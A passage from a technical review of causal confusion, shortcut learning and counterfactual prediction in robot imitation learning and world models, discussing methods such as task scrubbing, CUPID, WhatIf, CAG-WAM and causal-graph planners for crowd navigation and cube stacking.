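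2. Give the network the remaining numbers and a list of which ones it received, so that it can distinguish a hidden number from one that happens to be zero. The network learns to predict the expert's action from any set.
3. Pick a set, let the matching policy run for one episode, and record its total reward.
4. Fit a weight for each number that estimates how much including it adds to the reward. This takes 30 weights instead of a billion separate scores.
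5. Pick new sets that favour numbers with high weights, and repeat. Finally, keep the most probable set.

If an expert is available, the program can replace the trials in step 3 with questions. It finds the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do in them, and scores each set by how well its policy matches the answers.

In the two control tasks, trials recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes, and the method identified the correct causes. A well-known rival method, which trains the learner to make its whole runs resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in one task. Asking the expert questions also helped, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert to label the situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in one task and tens of thousands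 in the other to earn similar rewards.

The Atari games were harder because a screen image is not a list of separate causes. Another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. Trials improved the policy in all three games, and in two of them it did as well as a policy trained on compressed images without the misleading number. Asking an expert questions didn't help in the games, probably because agreement with an expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy plays.

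The inputs need to represent causes separately from other cues. When the researchers mixed the three inputs of one control task so that each number contained some of all three, the average score fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with questions to the expert. After the mixing, no choice of numbers could remove the misleading cue without also removing part of a real cause.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a modern policy for a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table during training, and an ordinary policy succeeded much less often when they were removed. Chen and colleagues report that their version did much better, and about as well as a policy trained on randomly varied scenes.

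They also prove that the method can learn the expert's rule even when the observations affect one another. This doesn't contradict the mixing result, because mixing is a separate problem: an image network can still encode a red cube and its neighbours in the same number.

The original method is easiest to use where failures do little harm, as in a game that can restart after a bad trial. Engineers can't safely test on a public road whether a car brakes for the right reason.

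### Policies that repeat themselves

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known forms of causal confusion. In the **inertia problem**, a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the **copycat problem**, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. Both cues predict the expert's actions well in the recordings, because experts rarely change their actions from one moment to the next.

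Robots need memory. One that searches drawers for a key has to know which drawers it has already opened. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot a seven-digit password to enter on a set of buttons, so it had to keep track of how many digits it had entered. A policy that received past images succeeded in 56% of trials.

The researchers then trained the same policy to also output the number of presses, the information the task required. It became better at counting presses in new expert recordings, but its accuracy on its own runs fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate to 19%. The extra training apparently made the policy rely more on cues that only worked in expert recordings.

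Mark and colleagues attribute this to training data that covers too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrators seldom make mistakes, so a robot that misses a grasp immediately has a history unlike any in its training data. On a real two-armed robot, policies given past images sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with an empty gripper. Averaged over four tasks that required memory, these policies succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 14% for policies given only the current images.

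One solution is to give the policy fewer past images. A vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, checks about once a second whether a relevant event has happened, such as a drawer opening. The policy receives the current images and one image from each event, so a run with three missed grasps looks much like a run with none. This raised the average success rate to 54%. People still had to define the relevant events for each task, and the checks took three to five seconds, a delay that sometimes caused mistakes.

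### Tying a task to a camera or a background

Vision-language-action models should be able to tell from the instruction what to do. But if every demonstration of a task has the same background, the background identifies the task just as well, and a model can learn to rely on it instead. This is called **shortcut learning**. When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the camera positions of two tasks, some models carried out the wrong one. They also developed a remedy called **task scrubbing**.

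During training, an extra classifier predicts the task from the model's image features. Training improves this classifier while also adjusting the image features to make it fail. Because the features keep changing, the instruction becomes a more consistent indicator of the task. The task information is still there, and a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the images.

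The table shows results from their simulated tasks with the largest difference in camera position. A shortcut means the model attempted the task that matched the camera position instead of the instruction.

| Model | Scrubbing | Success, cameras swapped | Shortcuts, cameras swapped | Success, usual cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 0% | 99% | 70% |
| π0 | Yes | 48% | 0% | 69% |
| π0.5 | No | 0% | 100% | 66% |
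| π0.5 | Yes | 28% | 28% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | No | 10% | 0% | 62% |
| SmolVLA | Yes | 73% | 0% | 74% |

The π0.5 figure is an average over three training runs. Scrubbing worked in two of them, but in the third the model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time.

Researchers instructed a physical robot to put a cup on the left or the right target. In training, the colour of the cup and a blue towel in the background both indicated the correct target. When the researchers reversed these cues, their variant of SmolVLA, built on a different vision-language model, followed the cues every time before scrubbing and the instruction every time afterwards.

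These results probably overstate how well the method works. The scrubbing strength needs tuning for each model, and Gerigk and colleagues tuned it using the success rate with reversed cues. An engineer who doesn't know which cue will mislead the robot can't tune it this way. The tests also involved only two tasks at a time.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered the viewpoint, background, camera or image quality in clips of robots at work. One network learned to give the same description to two versions of the same clip, and another learned to describe what different clips with the same alteration had in common. The policy then learned to predict the first network's description of the next few moments and to keep the alterations out of its representation of the scene.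 Altering the background while keeping the movements fixed is an intervention on the background, so the method can separate the background from the movements.

On a physical robot with swapped cues, success rose from 30% to 80%, and shortcuts fell from 47% to none. A version that described the current moment instead of predicting the future did as well, with 83% success and no shortcuts, so prediction does not explain why the shortcuts disappeared. Prediction may have helped with other visual changes, such as cast shadows and clutter, where success was 82% with it and 77% without, but the margins of error overlap.

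Kim and colleagues also tested the policy in simulation on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters the camera, lighting, background and image quality of standard tasks. The policy averaged 69%, compared with 38% for an ordinary policy trained on the same altered images, so varied images alone were not enough to match its score.

General-purpose models may depend less on such cues. Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.6% on selected LIBERO-Plus tasks with prompting alone. Kim and colleagues used a different selection of tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable.

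### Finding the demonstrations behind a failure

Scrubbing and altered images both require engineers to know roughly what kind of cue might mislead the policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, start from the robot's failures instead and trace them back to particular demonstrations:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it, scoring each success as 1 and each failure as −1.
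2. For every action the policy took, estimate how much more likely it would have been if a given demonstration had counted slightly more in training. This uses the network's gradients, so nobody has to retrain it.
3. Add up these estimates for each run, multiply by the run's score and average over the runs.
4. Drop the demonstrations with the lowest results, or add new ones with high results, and retrain.

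A demonstration that pushed the policy towards the actions it took in failed runs gets a negative result.

In their bookshelf test, a robot arm had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but most of the horizontal pulls were in front of a white background. When the researchers tested the policy with only the white background, it often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, making that book fall. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. After the method reselected the demonstrations, a retrained policy succeeded in 84%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

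A rival method compared the robot's successful and failed runs and seems to have identified the stacked book as the cause of failure. This comparison could not have identified the background, which was the same in every run. CUPID could identify it because the background varied in the training data.

In another test, demonstrators tucked a bin under a shelf in one of two ways, sliding it in two-thirds of the demonstrations. When the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, the policy failed every time. When trained on reselected demonstrations, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

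The method estimates each demonstration's effect separately, so it can miss demonstrations that matter only in combination. Producing the estimates also takes about as much computation as training the policy. Most importantly, the robot has to encounter the misleading situation during the test runs, and some demonstrations have to show the right behaviour there.

### Wrong causes or distribution shift

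Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures come from distribution shift, made worse by feedback, rather than from mistaking correlates for causes. A policy's actions affect what it observes next, so a small error can lead to situations the expert never recorded, where the policy makes more errors.

Suppose a task takes T steps and the policy errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. If each error could lead to errors at all the remaining steps, the total could reach T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 errors per run, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't build up. If the policy meets no situation more than C times as often as the expert did, the bound is CTε, or 2 errors per run when C is 20.

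Spencer and colleagues also object to the word "confounder", because the common cause in de Haan and colleagues' set-up is the previous observation and action, and both are in the data. If the network receives everything that matters, has unlimited data covering every situation and can represent the expert's rule, copying the expert gives the right policy. Spencer and colleagues blame the failures on limited data or on networks that can't represent the rule. When they repeated some experiments in which imitation had done badly, including de Haan and colleagues', stronger training and different networks gave reasonable results.

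They agree that causes missing from the data are a separate problem that can ruin a policy even with unlimited data. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* also distinguishes hidden confounders from causal confusion, in which the misleading cue is among the policy's inputs.

The car example shows how much of the dispute is about words. Suppose the network's error in detecting pedestrians can't go below 3%. When the light is off, the driver starts braking in 1 of every 180 decisions and keeps driving in the other 179. The network detects a pedestrian in 97% of the braking decisions and wrongly detects one in 3% of the others, or about 5.4 decisions. So when the light is off and the network detects a pedestrian, the driver is braking only 15% of the time (0.97 out of 6.34), and the best prediction is to keep driving. More recordings of the same driver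 would only confirm this, and a policy that makes the best predictions would never start to brake. If the detection error were below 1 in 180, or about 0.6%, the best prediction would be to brake, and enough data would teach the policy to do so.

De Haan and colleagues' diagnosis suggests removing the light. The network then has to treat all 20 braking decisions alike. The driver is braking in 78% of the cases where the network detects a pedestrian (19.4 out of 24.8), so the policy stops for pedestrians, although its agreement with the driver on held-out data falls from 99.2% to 97%.

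Spencer and colleagues would keep the light as an input but give more weight to recorded situations that the policy, run in a simulator, meets more often than the expert did. If a pedestrian stays in view for the same two seconds, a car that never brakes would meet the pedestrian with the light off in 20 of 200 decisions, compared with 1 for the expert. That single recorded decision therefore counts 20 times, and the probability that the driver is braking is again 78%. Reweighting changes the policy's behaviour, so the method has to repeat the calculation until the policy stops changing.

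Both diagnoses therefore lead to a policy that brakes, but their practical requirements differ. Removing the light requires knowing, or finding out by trial, that it is not a cause. Reweighting requires a good simulator and an expert who has been in every relevant situation at least occasionally. Spencer and colleagues proved guarantees for reweighting but did not show it beating ordinary imitation, because ordinary imitation already did well on the standard benchmarks, which they concluded were too easy.

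### Whether more data removes the shortcut

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies to find out when long histories hurt performance. They used five simulated tasks, each with half the usual number of demonstrations, the usual number, and twice the usual number. With half the usual data, longer histories reduced success in several tasks. This drop shrank with more data, and in one task it was no longer statistically significant at twice the usual amount. Longer histories did not affect success at picking up a block with any amount of data.

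The type of network also mattered, as one common design failed badly with long histories while another did well on the same data. Using the better design and 100 demonstrations, the researchers trained a real robot to add exactly two scoops of marshmallows to a bowl, and it had a high success rate. Mark and colleagues' policy with past images had succeeded only 25% of the time on a similar task, though on a different robot. In another of Mark and colleagues' tasks, swapping mugs in a coffee machine, adding demonstrations at first made the policy with past images worse, but with enough of them it performed as well as their own method.

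Agarwal and colleagues point out that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion explains failures in this type of policy. When their policies with long histories failed, it was usually because they handled the object poorly, and most of the policies that completed the movements also remembered what they had to do. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, which fits Spencer and colleagues' account.

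More data helps when the recordings contain exceptions to the shortcut. The driver's recordings contain an exception each time the driver starts to brake, so a larger dataset has more of them. Gerigk and colleagues' training data had none because each task always came with its own camera position. The camera and the instruction predicted the task equally well, so a policy could not learn which one to follow from any number of similar demonstrations, though it could from a few with the cameras swapped. The bookshelf data was an intermediate case, with enough exceptions for CUPID to keep.

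Guo and colleagues describe a case in which they say no amount of data helps. Their method leaves a large pretrained model unchanged and trains a small network to correct its actions. When the robot is about to make a mistake, a person takes over, and the small network learns the difference between the person's action and the action the large model proposed.

Suppose the large model proposes moving the gripper 10 mm to the right and the person moves it 4 mm. The correction is −6 mm. If the small network receives the proposed 10 mm as an input, it can get the right answer by cancelling the 10 and adding 4. But then it has to work out the person's whole action from the camera images, and the large model contributes nothing. Guo and colleagues prove that this is exactly the same problem as training the small network to imitate the person directly:

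correction − (person's action − proposed action) = (proposed action + correction) − person's action

The left side is the small network's error when it learns corrections. The right side is the error of an ordinary imitator whose output is the sum in brackets. The two errors are equal in every example, so the same solution is best for both problems.

This doesn't conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' results. The proof shows that more data can't make the two problems different, but it doesn't show that more data won't help. With enough takeovers, a network could learn to copy the person well. But people take over only a few times, in exactly the situations where a much larger model has already failed.

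Guo and colleagues solve this by leaving the proposed action out of the small network's inputs. This raised a real robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket from 10% to 53% after two hours of human data. Their proof can't fully explain the improvement, because the small network still receives the camera images and the robot's position. If these determined the large model's proposal, a flexible enough network could work out the proposal from them and cancel it. The fix probably works because that calculation is too hard for a small network with little data.

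## Predicting what another action would have done

When a person takes over from a robot, the log records the result of the person's action but not what would have happened if the robot had acted instead. A robot that has just failed faces a similar question when it tries to determine whether a different action would have worked. Both questions are counterfactual, and answering them takes three steps.

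### Infer, replace, predict

Suppose a robot pushes a red block into a blue one at 0.6 metres per second, and the blue block slides 6 cm. The task needed it to slide 12 cm. Would a push at 0.9 metres per second have been enough? A simple model of the scene is

distance in cm = k × speed²

where k is a hidden number that depends on the friction and on the weights of the blocks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual by a procedure that works like this here:

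1. **Abduction:** infer the hidden quantities from what happened. Since 6 = k × 0.36, k is 16.7.
2. **Action:** replace the action in the model and leave the rest alone, so the speed becomes 0.9.
3. **Prediction:** run the model again with the inferred values. The blue block would have slid 16.7 × 0.81 = 13.5 cm.

The harder push would have been enough. Before the first push, the robot might have known only that k lies between 8 and 24 for blocks like these, and it would then have predicted a slide of between 6.5 and 19.4 cm.

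Some hidden factors, such as friction, persist across attempts, while others, such as a slight slip of the gripper, occur only once. A counterfactual about a past attempt keeps both kinds as they were. A prediction for the next attempt keeps only the persistent ones, because the gripper won't slip in exactly the same way again.

World models usually skip the first step. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, give the example of a recorded drive in which a red car comes out of a side street. They ask what the camera would have shown if the driver had accelerated. A driving world model normally receives the video up to the moment of choice and the new trajectory. Nothing in that video shows that a red car is about to appear, so the model generates a plausible street without one, even though the car would have come out anyway.

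The researchers replayed scenes in a simulator with a different action to get a true answer for comparison. Two world models of different types both failed to match it. The researchers then gave the models the rest of the recording, without retraining them. They turned its frames into 3D points, moved the camera to where it would have been, and had the model fill in only what the recording didn't show. This recovered much of what the models had missed. The method relies on other drivers having no time to react within the first second or so, so the new action changes little except the viewpoint. A robot arm's actions usually change more than that, because they move the objects in question.

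### Two grasps that each work 70% of the time

The blocks gave a definite answer because the formula said how speed, friction and distance are related. Data alone may not provide this. Suppose a robot can grasp objects from the top or from the side, and thousands of trials show that each grasp works 70% of the time. If the robot had used the side grasp wherever it used the top one, how often would it have turned a success into a failure? Here are three possibilities for 100 attempts:

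| Which attempts fail | Both grasps work | Only the top grasp works | Only the side grasp works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones for both grasps | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Unrelated ones | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Different ones for each grasp | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each grasp works 70 times in every row, so trials that use one grasp or the other can't distinguish the rows. The side grasp fails on 30 attempts, so switching to it from the top grasp would lose at most 30 successes, and none if the top grasp fails on the same 30. The chance that switching turns a success into a failure could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 30%.

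The difference matters most after a failure. When the top grasp fails, the side grasp would have worked in none of those cases in the first row, 70% in the second and all in the third. The robot can't check this directly, because the first grasp moves the object. If failures come from something lasting, such as the object's shape, the robot can put the object back, try the other grasp and learn over many objects which row is closest. If failures depend on exactly how the fingers landed, the robot would need a simulator that can restore the same state.

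Yang and colleagues, whose WhatIf design also includes the proof about logged actions, prove the general point with two imaginary systems. In both, a hidden number U follows a bell-shaped curve centred on zero:

- In the first system, actions A and B both give the result U.
- In the second, A gives U and B gives −U.

Because the curve is symmetrical, −U has the same distribution as U. Each action therefore produces the same spread of results in both systems, and no experiment that tries one action at a time can tell them apart. If U is how far to the right of its target a block ends up, and action A put the block 1.5 cm to the right, then B would have put it in the same place in the first system and 1.5 cm to the left of the target in the second.

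Using the average effect doesn't solve this, because the average effect of switching is zero in both systems. The prediction is therefore 1.5 cm to the right both times, which is 3 cm wrong in the second system. Yang and colleagues show that the average squared error of this method equals the variance of the individual effects, which is 0 in the first system and 4 in the second.

### A graph that changes with the action

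WhatIf performs all three steps:

1. One network infers the hidden situation from the history and the observed result. The situation includes properties of the whole scene, of each object and of each pair of objects, plus the one-off noise.
2. A second network draws a causal graph for each candidate action. Its arrows show which objects the action would affect, and each arrow has a strength.
3. The model predicts the result of each action in the same inferred situation.

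In the push, the graph has an arrow from the gripper to the red block and another from the red block to the blue one. If the robot had lifted the red block instead, the second arrow would have disappeared and the blue block would have stayed where it was. A harder push would have kept both arrows but changed their strengths. The model uses the same small networks for every pair of objects, so it can work with any number of objects.

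To predict the counterfactual result, the model starts from what the robot observed and adds the difference between its predictions for the two actions. If both predictions for the blue block are 0.5 cm too short, the errors cancel. Objects that neither action reaches keep their observed positions.

The design still needs a way to choose between systems like the two in the proof. Yang and colleagues assume that the hidden situation is the same whichever action the robot takes, and they train the model with a round trip. The model predicts the result of another action, infers the situation from that prediction, and must then recover the original result for the original action. But both systems in the proof use the same U for both actions, and both pass this check. In the second, a result of 1.5 becomes −1.5 and then 1.5 again. The check can detect inconsistent predictions, but it can't show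 which consistent model is right. That requires knowledge of physics or a simulator that runs different actions from the same state. The design uses such a simulator when one is available.

### Comparing plans in the same situation

The planner in WhatIf compares each new plan with the current one. It draws a possible situation, such as a heavy block on a rough table, runs both plans in it and records the difference in score. It repeats this for many situations and averages the differences.

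Comparing two plans in the same situations gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. If the plans' scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated difference is 1 − ρ times what it would be if the planner drew separate situations for each plan. For example, if each plan's score has a standard deviation of 10 points and ρ is 0.9, estimating the difference with a standard error of half a point takes 800 situations per plan when they are drawn separately and 80 when both plans share them. ρ is often high for similar plans because they usually succeed or fail together, since the same heavy block hampers both.

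This gain is an average difference, so it doesn't depend on whether the two plans actually fail in the same situations. The planner's other rule does depend on this, because it rejects a new plan if the chance of doing worse than the current plan in the same situation is above a limit. Suppose the current plan works 70% of the time and a new one 80%. Anywhere from 0 to 20% of attempts could succeed under the current plan but fail under the new one. If the model treats the failures as unrelated, it puts the figure at 14%, and a planner with a 5% limit would keep the current plan even though it fails more often. A robot that only has to drop as few objects as possible should switch.

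After each attempt, the planner also looks for the action that would have done best in the situation it inferred. If no action would have done better, the choice of action wasn't to blame. For a retry, the planner keeps its estimates of weight and friction but draws new values for the one-off noise.

Yang and colleagues propose experiments to test all this, including some in CausalWorld, but report no results. Some evidence supports the narrower idea of comparing actions under the same conditions. In *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, Chen, Wang and Li (2026) trained a network to predict only how each action's result differs from the average over all candidate actions. A simulator copied each starting state and tried a different candidate in each copy, with the same noise and the same later actions. In four simulated control tasks, the researchers mixed a large drifting signal into every sensor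 reading. The drift was the same in every copy, so it cancelled out of the differences before training. The network ranked actions better than models trained to predict whole futures, but it compared only three to five candidates at a time, over 12 steps.

### Subtracting the future without the action

A robot in a kitchen can't copy the kitchen, but it can predict more than one future. **World-action models** generate robot actions and predict future video in one system. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAG-WAM*, use such a model to predict two futures from the same camera images, one with a candidate action and one without it. A single scoring network rates both, and the **causal action gain** is

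gain = score of the future with the action − score of the future without it.

The system uses the gain both in training and in use. During training, the policy proposes eight candidate sequences of movements, and reinforcement learning makes those with a positive gain more likely and those with a negative gain less likely. In use, the policy proposes one sequence. If its gain is below 0.05, the policy receives information about both predicted futures and proposes a second sequence, and the robot carries out a blend of 70% the first and 30% the second.

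CAG-WAM succeeded in 74.2% of attempts on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of 24 kitchen tasks, against 71.5% for Cosmos Policy, the best earlier system in the comparison. On the four LIBERO suites it reached 99.8%, against 98.5% for the best earlier systems. Most of the gain on RoboCasa came from picking up and placing objects (60.8% against 55.8%), while success with drawers and levers didn't improve. These figures are for whole systems, and CAG-WAM also adds reinforcement learning and a second proposal, so they don't show how much the subtraction contributed.

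The subtraction can't change which candidate comes first, because the future without the action is the same for every candidate at a given moment. Suppose a gripper is already in a good position and three candidates would move it away:

| | Score with the action | Gain if the future without it scores 0.60 | Gain if the future without it scores 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
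| Candidate 2 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

Candidate 1 is best in both columns. But when the future without the action scores 0.60, all three gains are negative, so the robot can tell that none of the candidates helps. If the gripper starts in a bad position and that future scores only 0.30, all three help. The robot needs to know whether any candidate helps to decide whether to propose again, and it can't learn this by comparing the candidates only with each other.

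The subtraction's benefit in training is less clear. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average policy update unchanged, though it can make the updates more or less noisy. Guo and colleagues justify the subtraction as a way to deal with confounding, since the current scene influences both the robot's action and how the scene would change by itself. But both futures start from the same scene, so comparing them already holds that confounder fixed without the subtraction.

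The "future without the action" is also hard to learn. Demonstrations seldom show an arm doing nothing for several seconds, so the training data may not cover this future.

### Learning from failed actions

The action gain is only as accurate as the two predictions, and robot world models tend to predict success even for actions that fail. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also reports this bias. Xu and colleagues, whose altered demonstrations reduced the bias, also tested whether a released version of Cosmos Policy could tell successful runs from failed ones. When they compared a successful LIBERO run with a failed one, the model scored the successful run higher about half the time, which is no better than chance. An action gain computed from such scores would be mostly noise.

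Retraining on altered demonstrations from one LIBERO suite raised the figure from 50% to 74% on that suite. It rose to 63% and 59% on two others, but stayed at 49% on the suite with the longest tasks. Better predictions didn't improve the robot's task performance. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, compared with 96.8% when using a model with the same amount of ordinary training.

In another test, retraining the model on failed grasps for 5,000 steps reduced its success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and at closing a pair of doors from 30 to 23. This seems to be partly because the model was also learning to imitate the failed actions. When the researchers removed failures from the imitation part of the training, successes rose to 20 for the drawer and 30 for the doors, but the model then distinguished good actions from bad ones less clearly.

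*FACT* (2026) builds this separation into a world-action model from the start. Many such models first predict a future video and then work out which actions would produce it. A failed run is a bad training example for them because it teaches them to predict a failure and then the actions that lead to it. FACT chooses an action first, then predicts the resulting video and task progress, so a video of a dropped cup correctly shows what a loose grip leads to.

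In the code that Peng, Liang and colleagues released, FACT doesn't learn to imitate failed runs, but it learns from them to predict video and to predict less progress. The robot can also generate several candidate actions and choose the one with the highest predicted progress. The paper reports that FACT beat many existing systems in simulation and on real two-armed robots, and that it improved as the researchers added failed runs. But a failed run usually shows one action in one situation, so it can't show whether another action would have worked there.

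### Two meanings of "causal"

The C in FACT stands for "causal", which has two meanings in the names of robot models. It can refer to what an action changes, as in this report, or it can describe a system that uses only past inputs, as in signal processing and language models.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, mainly use the second meaning. Their model, LingBot-VA, arranges pieces of video and action in time order, and a mask stops each short chunk from using information from later ones. Their stated reason is that the present depends only on the past. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), which describes the next version, uses "causal" as the opposite of "bidirectional", the term for video generators whose earlier frames can depend on later ones.

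In practice, the mask lets the robot replace predicted images with real ones as they arrive. LingBot-VA averaged 92.9% on a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, against 88.7% for the next best system. But it normally predicts the next images from past images and actions, then infers the action that would produce them, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the robot did something else. Li and colleagues do add a step that predicts the effects of actions, but only those the arm is already carrying out. The method doesn't infer the hidden situation behind a past result, so it doesn't produce counterfactuals.

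Using data in time order doesn't remove confounding, either. A model that processed the corridor robot's log strictly in order, but without the obstacle readings, would still misestimate the effect of driving fast.

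## Causal models in working robots

Several robots, most of them simulated, use an explicit causal graph to choose an action, find the cause of a failure or suggest a correction. Many of them often succeed, but that doesn't show that the causal part of the system helped. A fair test would compare each robot with a system that has the same information but doesn't distinguish between observing a variable's value and setting it, and few studies include this comparison.

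| Task | Source of the causal graph | Tested on | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering round crowds | Discovery from simulated data | Simulated and physical robot | Shortest path; in simulation, also a planner that keeps away from people |
| Asking people to step aside | Researchers wrote it | Simulated robot and people | The same data without adjustment |
| Correcting a badly placed cube | Discovery from random simulated drops | Simulated cubes, 12 physical runs | No correction |
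| Adding a cube to an uneven tower | Researchers wrote it | Simulated robot, physical demonstration | Always aiming for the centre |
| Pouring without spilling | Discovery from random simulated pours | Simulated arm | None |
| Replacing a rejected plan | Researchers named the causes | Simulated robot | Drawing another plan at random |
| Passing a hidden magnet | Researchers wrote it | Simulated grid | The same planner with uncorrected probabilities |

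### Steering round crowds

The most complete of these systems is the one behind the corridor example in the first section. An earlier version, which Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2025) described in *Causality-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, ran only in simulation. In November 2026, Castri and colleagues put it on a physical TIAGo robot. In its graph, the time and the place affect how crowded a spot is, crowds and obstacles slow the robot down, and speed and obstacles affect the battery. It works like this:

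1. A simulated robot drives around for an hour in each of two scenes, a poster session and a buffet. A variant of PCMCI finds the graph, which matched what the researchers expected.
2. For each variable, the system counts how often each value occurred with each combination of its direct causes, and stores the results in a table.
3. The physical robot records two minutes of data in each real scene. The system uses these to recalculate the tables but leaves the graph alone.
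4. To plan a route, the robot gives each stretch a cost, which is its length plus 10 times the expected crowd density plus 5 times the expected battery drain. It then takes the cheapest route.

Learning the graph from real data would have taken about two hours of recording, so the third step saves a lot of time.

In the physical test, 20 volunteers queued along the walls of a corridor or moved between mock food stations. The researchers asked them to behave naturally but told them which groups to form. The comparison planner took the shortest path.

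| | Shortest path | Causal planner |
|---|---|---|
| Poster session, waypoints reached | 3 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Poster session, planned route | 21.5 m | 36.8 m |
| Buffet, waypoints reached | 2 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Buffet, planned route | 19.2 m | 30.6 m |

The nine or ten waypoints are not separate trials, because they lie along a single route and a robot that gets stuck after the third misses all the rest. The figures also seem to come from one run per planner in each scene. Castri and colleagues leave larger physical trials to future work. The simulated evidence is stronger, with 200 trials per method. In simulation, the causal planner also beat a planner that keeps its distance from people, both in the conference scenes where it had learned the graph and in an airport.

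So avoiding places where crowds are likely does seem to help, but it is much less clear that causal reasoning does. The system's crowd forecast is the expected density at a place given do(time = now). Because nothing in the graph causes the time or the place, the intervention removes no arrows, and the forecast is just the average density recorded at that place and time. With two minutes of data per scene, this amounts to a map of where people stood during the recording. A planner with the same map and the same costs would choose the same routes without any causal graph. The physical test didn't include such a planner, though they already exist. *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) cites work from as early as 2018 that plans routes using maps of how people usually move.

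The battery estimate uses causal reasoning to adjust for obstacles, which affect both speed and drain. Castri and colleagues tested it in simulation, running 50 trips at each of five obstacle probabilities from 10% to 50%. The adjusted estimate predicted drain more accurately than the uncorrected one at every level. Both estimates came from the same model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the causal correction. But the physical runs were too short to drain the battery noticeably.

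The correction might seldom change a route, even on long trips. The planner assumes the robot's top speed on every stretch, and the formula uses one overall probability of obstacles. If this makes the expected drain per metre the same everywhere, the battery term only gives distance more weight. The poster-session detour was 15.3 m longer than the shortest path. Ignoring the battery, and assuming that the system measures distance in metres and density in people per square metre, the detour is worthwhile if the densities along the short route add up to at least 1.53 more than those along the detour. Nine waypoints with one person per 6 square metres would be about enough. A wrong battery estimate would move that threshold, but the planner would still take the crowd into account. A correct estimate would matter more if the robot used it to choose its speed, which this planner doesn't do.

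### Asking people to move

The TIAGo's graph has no arrow from the robot's behaviour to where people stand, so its planner can avoid a crowd but can't predict whether the crowd would make way. Baldo and colleagues studied this question using light signals, and adjusting for suitcases turned an apparent 21-point loss from signalling into a 6-point gain.

The pedestrians in that study were simulated too. Five of them walked set routes through a T-shaped corridor, and when the robot flashed its light, the program always made those nearby move to one of two spots out of the way. The study can therefore estimate how much it helps the robot to have people move aside, given that suitcases may still block the way, but not whether real people would respond to the light.

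The researchers wrote the causal graph from the simulator's rules and left out an arrow from the crowd before the robot's decision to the crowd after it. That arrow almost certainly belongs there. When the robot didn't signal, it took the two readings less than a tenth of a second apart, so the first nearly determines the second. With the arrow included, the analysis has to adjust for the initial crowd as well as the suitcases. Baldo and colleagues did this as a check, using only the combinations of crowd and suitcases for which the robot sometimes signalled and sometimes didn't, and the estimated gain rose to 11 points.

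A simpler analysis would need no graph. Whenever the gap ahead looked too narrow, the program had a 65% chance of signalling, so those trips formed a randomised experiment. The robot signalled 38 times, so there were probably about 58 such trips, some 20 of them without a signal. Comparing the trips with and without a signal would estimate the effect of signalling, including the five-second wait that came with it, even if nobody had recorded the suitcases. The same design would work in a real corridor, where the result would also reflect how many people ignore the light.

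### Stacking cubes

Causal graphs can also help a robot to predict and explain its own failures. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, developed a method for stacking 5 cm cubes:

1. A simulator drops one cube onto another 40,000 times, from random heights and with random offsets of up to 3 cm in each direction.
2. The PC algorithm finds which variables affect success. A table then gives the chance of success for each of 75 combinations of offset and height.
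3. Before a new drop, the robot looks up its chance of success. If this is too low, a search moves outward through neighbouring combinations until it finds one that is good enough.
4. The robot moves the cube to the middle of that range. The difference between the two positions also serves as the explanation, such as "the cube was too far to the right".

In simulation, this reduced failures from 74% to 1.9%. The model also predicted failure for 42% of the drops that would have succeeded, but such an error only leads to an unnecessary adjustment.

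The baseline was the same set of random drops without correction. Real robots don't aim at random, and a rule that always centred the cube might have worked as well as the correction. The causal graph wasn't needed for the predictions either. The simulator chose the offsets at random, so nothing confounded them, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same drops could have learned the same probabilities.

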